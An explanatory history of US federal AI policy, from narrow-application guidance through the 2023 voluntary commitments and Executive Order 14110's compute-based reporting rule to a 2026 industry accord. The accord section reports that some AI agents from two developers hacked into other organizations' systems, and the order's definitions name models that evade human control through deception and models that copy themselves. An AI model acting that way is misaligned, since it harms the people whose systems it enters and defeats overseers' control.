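# How US federal AI policy moved from narrow applications to frontier models, 2023–2024

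## Narrow AI, general-purpose AI, and US policy before 2023

US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists largely of presidential directives and agency guidance for carrying them out. Congress has passed few statutes on the subject. Until 2023, officials treated AI as a collection of applications, such as software that ranks job applicants or searches photographs for military targets, and focused mostly on how people used each one. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the White House added measures for the most capable AI models themselves, regardless of how people used them. This change stems from a technical difference between narrow and general-purpose AI systems.

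### Two kinds of system

A narrow AI system does one task or a few closely related ones. Software that scans aerial imagery for targets, an example from the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), is narrow. Engineers typically train such software on photographs in which people have marked the targets. It can then mark targets in new photographs, but it cannot do an unrelated task such as drafting a letter. People evaluating it know roughly what to check, such as how many targets it misses, how often it mistakes other objects for targets, and how badly it performs in fog.

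Most of the AI that governments cared about in the 2010s was narrow. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the Washington think tank CSIS traces face recognition, voice recognition and recommendation engines to the boom in deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) that began in 2012. It describes these systems as much more application-specific than the models that followed.

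GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a general-purpose model, which means it can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. OpenAI trained it to predict text, and users set it tasks by typing instructions. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, credited it with "a passable job" on a wide range of tasks, many of which nobody had explicitly trained it to do. Its successors do much better. They also pointed out that the ability to take on a task from a written prompt came with scale, as models grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and that nobody had trained for it or anticipated it. So even the developer of such a model learns what it can do partly by trying it.

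The same Stanford group coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey that these models are unfinished and that companies adapt them to build products. The two terms cover much the same models, but "general-purpose" describes what a model can do, while "foundation" describes its place in the supply chain.

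A model's parameters consist mostly of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do during training, and it measures the size of a training run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

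### Rules for uses and rules for models

A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with an AI system. For example, it might require an employer that screens applicants with software to check the results for discrimination. A model-based rule applies because of properties of the model, such as its training compute or its score on a test of hacking skill, so it can apply before anyone uses the model.

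Use-based rules work well for narrow systems because the use is known from the start and testers can design a test for it. A general-purpose model may have no definite use to test. A recurring theme of Bommasani and colleagues' study is that people find it easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about a model that others could adapt to any number of unforeseen systems.

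Use-based rules also create a problem of responsibility. If a hospital builds a triage tool on another organization's foundation model, the rule applies to the hospital, which did not choose the training data and may have no way to inspect the model. Any defect in the model passes to every product built on it, so a hundred deployers may each have to discover the same flaw. Some of the worst misuse also involves no regulated user. Rules for hospitals and employers do not cover someone who steals a model's weights or gets a model to help with a cyberattack.

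Model-based rules must specify which models they cover, which is difficult. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, considers two features that a regulator might use to separate foundation models from narrow ones: the breadth of the training data and the range of tasks the model can serve. Data on many economically useful tasks would count as broad, unlike weather data, and a large language model has many uses, while a model that only generates music has few. The paper acknowledges that these ideas may be too vague for a legal definition and suggests that a regulator could instead list types of model architecture, or behaviors such as competently answering questions on many topics. Defining coverage by training compute avoids some of the vagueness, because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, but compute is only an indirect measure of what the finished model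 can do.

The older rules also still apply to people who use general-purpose models. An employer who ranks applicants with a chatbot, for example, is still subject to employment law. President Biden wrote in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". The case for model-based rules is that they cover what use-based rules miss, which is a stronger argument for adding them to use-based rules than for replacing those rules.

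### What each presidential instrument can do

An executive order is a signed directive in which the president tells executive branch officials to take or stop some action. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), the orders are numbered, cite the president's legal authority and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An order binds federal agencies, but it binds a private company only where a statute already gives the president or an agency power over that company. A later president can revoke it with a signature. Most AI orders also end with a standard clause that bars anyone from suing to enforce them against the government. They are subject to existing law and to the money Congress appropriates.

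The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and reviews draft regulations, turns executive orders into working instructions through memoranda to agency heads. A memorandum can set deadlines, require plans and specify how agencies should weigh a proposed rule. It binds agencies to the extent the law permits, and affects companies indirectly when an agency writes a regulation or buys software. Some AI directives exclude the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, while others include them.

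In a national security memorandum, the president sets policy and assigns tasks to the departments and agencies that handle defense, intelligence and related work. Biden called these documents NSMs, and Trump calls his NSPMs, or national security presidential memorandums. The president may classify all or part of a memorandum. It binds only the executive branch. Discussing Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, CSIS noted that Congress, the states and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and permits for data centers and power lines, where the White House can "seek to lead and persuade" but has little ability to command.

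### Federal AI documents from 2019 to early 2023

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which launched the American AI Initiative, and a companion NSPM on protecting the American advantage in AI. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the order followed pledges of big investments in AI by China and other countries, and competition is its main subject. Trump told agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more federal data and computing resources to researchers, and train more workers in AI. He provided no new money, which the administration said was up to Congress. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which shows how far it was from regulating any kind of system. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents,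 lists the order as enacted.

In the same order, Trump gave OMB 180 days to tell agencies how to approach rules for AI in the private sector. OMB took nearly 21 months, according to the government technology news site FedScoop (2020), and issued memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, on November 17, 2020. Vought (2020), then OMB director, wrote that the memorandum "focuses on 'narrow' (also known as 'weak') AI", meaning systems that learn to perform domain-specific or specialized tasks. He chose to focus on only part of the statutory definition of AI that he adopted in the same sentence, which also includes systems "designed to think or act like a human".

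M-21-06 covers AI outside government but not the government's own use. It sets out ten principles, including public participation, fairness, transparency and safety, but most of the guidance urges restraint in regulating. Vought told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that would hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". They were to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it replaced, and to regulate only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Otherwise they could use sector guidance, pilot programs or voluntary standards. He also warned against "rigid, design-based regulations" that prescribe technical specifications, because he expected AI to change too fast for them. The concern about pace also applies to compute thresholds, which attach a legal duty to a technical number without prescribing a design. A threshold that covers only a few giant models one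 year may cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

Agencies had until May 17, 2021 to send OMB their plans for following the memorandum. In its entire public response, *M-21-06* (2021), posted that August, the Department of Energy said it had "no information" to give. One department's response is weak evidence about the others, but it is consistent with the memorandum, which let agencies conclude that they did not need to do anything.

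The Pentagon acted first on the government's own AI, adopting five principles in February 2020 under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles followed 15 months of consultation by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, and the Associated Press reported that the department was then preparing to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield. They apply to both combat and non-combat work, alongside a separate directive on autonomous weapons. The reliability principle in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. This requirement is sensible for a target scanner, but a general-purpose model can meet it only if someone first restricts the model to a list of tasks.

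Trump extended the idea to civilian agencies on December 3, 2020, in *Executive Order 13960* (2020). Agencies were already using AI to fight fraud, review grant applications and model the weather, and the order's stated motive was to build the public trust that further adoption would depend on. It set nine principles for using AI and required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones. An agency that found an application at odds with the order had 120 days to draw up a plan to fix or retire it. The order exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, which are computer systems used for intelligence, military or classified work.

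The accuracy principle in Executive Order 13960 (2020) requires agencies to keep each application of AI consistent with "the use cases for which that AI was trained". Those use cases are clear for software that spots fraudulent claims, but hard to identify for a model that learned to predict text from a vast range of writing. The order also leaves out AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, where office workers now use general-purpose models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which still cites the order as one legal basis for agencies' AI inventories, closes some of that gap by requiring consolidated reporting on certain widely used commercial AI.

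The Biden administration's first large statement on AI started from the people on the receiving end. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced the project in October 2021, when it said, as EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) recalls, that the country should clarify the rights it expects "data-driven technologies to respect". (EPIC is a privacy advocacy group.) The finished text, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, came out on October 4, 2022. It opens with the harms that prompted it, including biased algorithms in hiring and credit and unsafe systems in patient care. Its five principles say that people should have

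- safe and effective systems,
- protection from algorithmic discrimination,
- control over their data,
- notice that an automated system is in use and an explanation of its results,
- a human alternative, where appropriate.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covers automated systems that have the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Size and technique are irrelevant, so it covers a simple formula for scoring loans but not a huge model with no such potential. A chatbot is covered when someone uses it to decide who gets an apartment. The Blueprint had no legal force. The disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* calls it "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

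The last of these documents came closest to covering the new kind of model. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to produce a guide to managing AI risks. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern (set up policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and the risks), measure, and manage. NIST describes it as "use-case agnostic", and it does suit any sector. But NIST expects most users to begin work on a particular system with mapping, which starts from the system's intended purposes and "targeted application scope". Mapping gives an organization enough knowledge to make a first decision on whether to go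 ahead with the system.

NIST anticipated the problems of general-purpose AI in its AI Risk Management Framework and described them fairly, though the framework gives developers no duties. An appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software notes that failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models with emergent properties. It also says that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", the kind that produces text, images or other content. Another concern is "off-label" use, where developers train a system in one domain and somebody fine-tunes it for another. NIST also warns that a company deploying a pre-trained model may not recognize that its own use carries risks the developer never considered.

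### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the May 2023 meeting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, eight weeks after the Blueprint and two months before the NIST framework. It gave the public free access to a general-purpose language model through a chat interface, and within weeks people were using it for homework, computer code, legal drafts and many other tasks that OpenAI had not individually planned for. CSIS dates the rapid rise in importance of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to this release. The US government had already limited exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but none of its domestic policy documents from the previous four years placed any requirements on companies that trained such models.

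OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. It reported that the model, which was not built for legal work, had passed a simulated bar exam, but declined to disclose how much compute it had used for training. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden stopped by. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had focused on automated systems in hiring, lending and health care, while this meeting was with the companies building the models. The same day, the White House announced that several developers would open their models to public testing at a hacker convention that August.

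## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, eleven weeks after the chief executives' May meeting, the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more joined on September 12, according to Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product.

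### The eight commitments and the scope clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to

1. red-team their major new models (test them by trying to make them fail or cause harm), with help from outside experts,
2. share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards,
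3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders,
4. reward outsiders who report flaws,
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin,
6. publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests,
7. research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy,
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

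A clause near the top of the document limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The pledges on red-teaming, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, AI-generated content and public reports refer to models or systems in scope, so the clause limits these five of the eight commitments. The other three do not depend on any particular model.

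The clause left out every model that the public could use in July 2023. OpenAI did not promise to red-team GPT-4 again, for example, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. The wording also favored companies behind the leaders. A company whose best model was much weaker than GPT-4 could release a better one without any of the five pledges applying, as long as the new model still trailed GPT-4. The White House also did not explain whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. The first reading would cover more models as ordinary ones overtook GPT-4, while the second would only ever cover a model that beat all others.

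The White House changed the test for which models the commitments covered for the September group. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Adobe or Cohere might never have released a covered model under the July wording, but the September wording covered any new model that surpassed the company's own best, even if it trailed OpenAI's. The September text also has more qualifications. It makes red-teaming subject to privacy law and contracts, and asks companies to pay attention to each listed risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

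Because of their scope clause, the commitments were the first White House measure aimed at frontier models as a class. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had covered a chatbot only for certain uses, while the commitments covered a sufficiently powerful model before it had any users and regardless of its use. Companies promised to test for risks that fit this approach, including help with making biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. The list also includes bias and discrimination, which reflect the older concern with how people use AI.

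The White House did not say how to measure a model's power. Each company could use training compute, test scores or another measure to judge whether the commitments covered a new model. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

### No legal force, deadlines or verification

The commitments were not legally binding. The White House set no penalties for breaking them and no deadlines for specific actions, although it said the companies were making them "immediately". Some of the pledges call for outside testing, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they do not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Only the sixth commitment clearly requires regular public reports, so outsiders had few ways to check the others.

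The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 did not undo the commitments. Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that companies would feel less federal pressure to act in the public interest.

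### What companies did

In 2024, journalists made the first checks on whether companies had kept their commitments. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of sharing information and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies technically met most commitments, often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments specifically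 mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

The study by Wang and colleagues is more recent and much more systematic. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

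The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Averages also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and passed automatically; the other eight averaged 84% |
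| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority |
| Share information | 53% | All 16 joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the list |
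| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study's summary gives a score of 17% for model weights instead of 23% only because it scores Palantir at zero rather than full marks. Anthropic and OpenAI earned their point for sharing information with the government through testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that did not exist when they signed the July 2023 commitments.

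These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how. But the researchers gave credit generously where the wording was vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

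It is also hard to tell how much the pledges changed what companies did. The July companies averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had at least 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fit the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of the good scores therefore probably reflect things that companies would have done anyway, such as describing a model's abilities, which all 16 did and which also helps to sell the model.

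### The case for and against pledges

The main attraction of voluntary commitments was speed. OMB had taken about 21 months to write its 2020 guidance for regulators, while the White House got signatures from seven leading developers less than three months after meeting some of their chief executives. The White House also did not need Congress to act, and Congress was still studying the subject. In September 2023, Michigan Public described the pledges as a "bridge" to government action.

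Voluntary pledges also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal before regulators choose one, and follow the same practices in several countries. People who spoke to Transformer said the commitments let policymakers see prototypes of rules in action. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president, said the commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. These are reasonable arguments for a temporary measure, especially when nobody yet knows how to write a good test for a dangerous model.

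Critics object that officials and executives negotiated the 2023 text without public debate or authorization from Congress, and that a company can revise its own promises at any time. If one company lowers its safety standards to save money, its rivals have a reason to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several approaches to governing AI, rates voluntary commitments by the leading labs as the weakest in institutional design. A pledge may make matters worse if it persuades the public that a company has changed when it has not, a danger that Wang and colleagues also raise.

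The compliance evidence supports the critics most clearly on accountability. After 17 months, researchers who had read hundreds of documents still could not tell whether many companies were keeping their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success, suit each company's role, and require regular public reports. Some signers barely develop models, so their promise to guard model weights means little. The case for the commitments as a bridge also depends on binding rules following them. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

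### The September 2026 accord

President Trump also turned to pledges. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other organizations' systems. All the companies except SpaceX had also signed the 2023 commitments. Leaders of Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, which signed in 2023, came to the White House but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

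The text was written quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Later reports, including *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), credited him with drafting it.

The accord has four parts, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company promised controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems. Each also promised to have an internal team check that the controls work and an independent auditor or evaluator assess them. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure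 that problems are fixed.

Unlike the 2023 scope clause, the accord does not exempt models already on the market. It applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", which it does not define. Monitoring during training could catch a dangerous model that the company never releases, while the 2023 red-teaming pledge applied to public releases. But the accord's four parts cover fewer topics, with no mention of watermarks, bias or rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Its auditors report to the company's board, not to the public.

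The accord, as first signed, had no more deadlines than the 2023 commitments. Companies agreed on dates at a December 3, 2026 meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last promise is weaker, since the White House said that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

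The accord is no more enforceable than the 2023 commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledges remain voluntary after the December meeting. A company that misses a date faces no stated penalty. The dates do make some failures easier to notice, such as not announcing a plan by December 31, but they apply to setting up the system, not to finishing an audit. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits that tested very different things.

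Experts split over the accord much as they had over the 2023 pledges. Two computer scientists at the University of Southern California disagreed about it in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, while Robin Jia questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

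The signers left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law, and Congress may do so in a different way. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

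## Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule for large AI models

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made part of the voluntary commitments a legal duty by requiring companies training very large models to report to the government on those models. This duty was a small part of a very long order with eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, responsible government use of AI, and leadership abroad. Later parts of the order gave agencies tasks under each principle, most with deadlines.

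The order's broad definition of AI, in section 3(b), comes from a 2020 statute. It covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. OMB had limited its 2020 guidance to narrow AI, such as spam filters, but Biden's order also covered more general systems such as GPT-4.

Much of the order continued the older approach of regulating how people use AI. For example, Biden told agencies with authority over critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, to assess at least once a year how using AI might make it more vulnerable to failures and attacks. The order's civil rights principle singled out hiring, housing and health care, much as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had. Biden also called for guidance on agencies' own use of AI, which OMB later issued as memorandum M-24-10.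 He left independent regulators out of his definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to join the infrastructure work.

Section 4 of the order, on safety and security, contains the model-based rules. Section 4.2(a) and (b) set out the reporting duty, which relies on a new legal category, the dual-use foundation model. Other parts of section 4 cover foreign customers of American cloud companies and models whose weights anyone can download.

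### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Section 3(k) of the order combines it with Stanford's term "foundation model" and lists five conditions that a "dual-use foundation model" must meet.

The model must be trained on broad data and must generally use "self-supervision", meaning it learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. The target scanners of the 2010s relied on such labels, so they would usually fail this test.

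The third condition is the only numerical one and requires at least "tens of billions of parameters". GPT-3 easily meets it, but GPT-2 does not. The fourth requires the model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. The order does not specify how to measure the breadth of the data or the range of contexts.

The last condition is about danger. The model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples:

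- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many possible targets,
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as" introduce the examples, so other serious risks count too. The third example describes a danger from the model's own behavior, while the other two describe people misusing a model. The definition also covers models whose developers have added safeguards to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities. Users sometimes get around safeguards, and someone who has the weights can train them away, so the definition depends on what the model could do without safeguards.

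Nobody can tell whether a model meets this last condition until it has been built and tested, but the government wanted to know about training runs in advance. Biden therefore required reports from companies developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. He told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for identifying these models and included interim conditions in the order. In practice, the interim conditions determined which companies had to report, while the definition gave the reason for requiring reports.

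### Who had to report, and what

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers had to provide information, on an ongoing basis, on three subjects:

1. current or planned training of dual-use foundation models, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers,
2. who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them,
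3. how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies were to report the results of tests based on it. Until NIST finished the guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on four risks: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely match risks in the July 2023 commitments, which also listed bias and discrimination.

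Separately, companies, individuals and other organizations had to report acquiring, developing or possessing a very large computing cluster, meaning a group of machines that can work together on one job. They had to include its location and total computing power. The requirement applied even if they did not train any models.

The order sets three interim thresholds:

- For models in general, the threshold is more than 10^26 operations of training compute (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
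- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it is more than 10^23 operations.
- For clusters, it is a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in machines that sit in a single data center and have network connections of over 100 gigabits per second.

The networking condition matters because the chips training a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Equally fast chips with slow connections would be much less useful for training such a model.

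The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because a specialized model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists narrow models that need little compute but have dangerous capabilities among the main limits of regulating AI through compute. A model trained mostly on protein sequences would probably fall outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since its training data are not broad and it has few uses outside biology. But the order's interim threshold covers "any model" above the limit, which suggests that Biden wanted reports on these models too.

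### How much computing the thresholds represent

At its theoretical peak, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, training a model that reaches the general threshold would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and large training runs often achieve only 30–40% of peak. At 35%, the same run would take about 33 days.

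Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that speed, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold. It would need about 320,000 of the older A100 chips, which perform 312 trillion operations per second. The order does not specify a number format, and the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 would reach the threshold by that measure.

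The model and cluster thresholds can apply to different companies. A developer with 25,000 H100s has a quarter of the computing power that would make its cluster reportable. But at 35% of peak, it could train a model past 10^26 operations in about 134 days and would have to report the model. A cloud company with 110,000 well-connected H100s would have to report its cluster even if it never trained a model of its own. At the same 35% of peak, 1,000 H100s would pass the much lower biological threshold in a little over three days.

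The general reporting threshold was higher than the compute used to train any model on the market in 2023. It was almost five times the roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The scope clause in the July commitments also covered only models more powerful than existing ones, but the order used a number that companies could calculate.

### No duty to test or ask permission

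The order required reports but set no safety standard. A company had to describe how it protected its model weights, but the order set no minimum level of protection. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. After that, companies had to report their models' performance in "relevant AI red-team testing", which could be read as assuming that they would test. Even on that reading, the order set no pass mark, and a company could release a model with alarming results. Companies also did not need permission to begin training.

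Some good summaries of the order misstate its requirements. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) states in its introduction that companies above the threshold must conduct red-teaming and secure their model weights. Its executive summary more accurately describes duties to notify the government, report on security measures and share test results.

The European Union set a lower threshold than the United States and imposed much heavier duties on developers of models above it. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

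The order was more useful in combination with the voluntary commitments. Fifteen companies had promised to red-team their most powerful new models, but nobody could make them share the results with the government. The order did not require companies to run tests, but any company above the threshold had to report the results of those it ran. Officials would then know about the largest training runs and the test results before Congress had passed any law on the subject. Sastry and colleagues call this benefit "visibility" and suggest mandatory reporting of training compute as one way to achieve it.

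### The Defense Production Act

Biden imposed the reporting duty on private companies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to help the president steer industry toward military needs. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to enforce or administer the Act. This explicitly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

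The Commerce Department explained how this power applied to AI in a September 2024 notice in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and dual-use foundation models could make their products much better. Other countries are adding such models to their defenses, so American defense companies need them to stay competitive. The government therefore needs to know how many companies are building these models or have the hardware to do so. It also needs to know about safety tests and security, because it cannot rely on a model in a weapon if the model behaves unpredictably or an enemy can tamper with it. And it needs the results of tests on dangerous capabilities to prepare defense companies for adversaries who use such models.

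Opponents of the order argued that the reporting requirement stretched the Defense Production Act, a law about military supply, to cover software companies that might have no defense contracts. The Act's history supports their view, but its wording supports the government's, because it lets the president collect information from "any person" and defines national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related activity". The government's case is weaker for questions that have less to do with supply. It is easy to see why an industry study would count the companies training large models, but harder to see why it would need data on whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office in charge of the reports, also described their purpose largely in terms of safety, reliability and preventing misuse, which made them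 look more like safety regulation.

A related objection was that Biden had ordered reports with no end date when Congress had authorized only studies. BIS replied, in effect, that it already used this power to survey industries about their finances, workforces and supply chains. The opponents had the better argument on this point, because those surveys are usually one-off assessments, while the AI reports would continue for as long as a company stayed above the thresholds.

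They could also cite the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The government could reasonably reply that the duty applied to only a handful of very rich companies and did not limit what they could build. A licensing system based on section 705 would have been much harder to defend, because that section gives the government power to collect information, not to forbid activities. This is probably one reason the order required reports rather than licenses.

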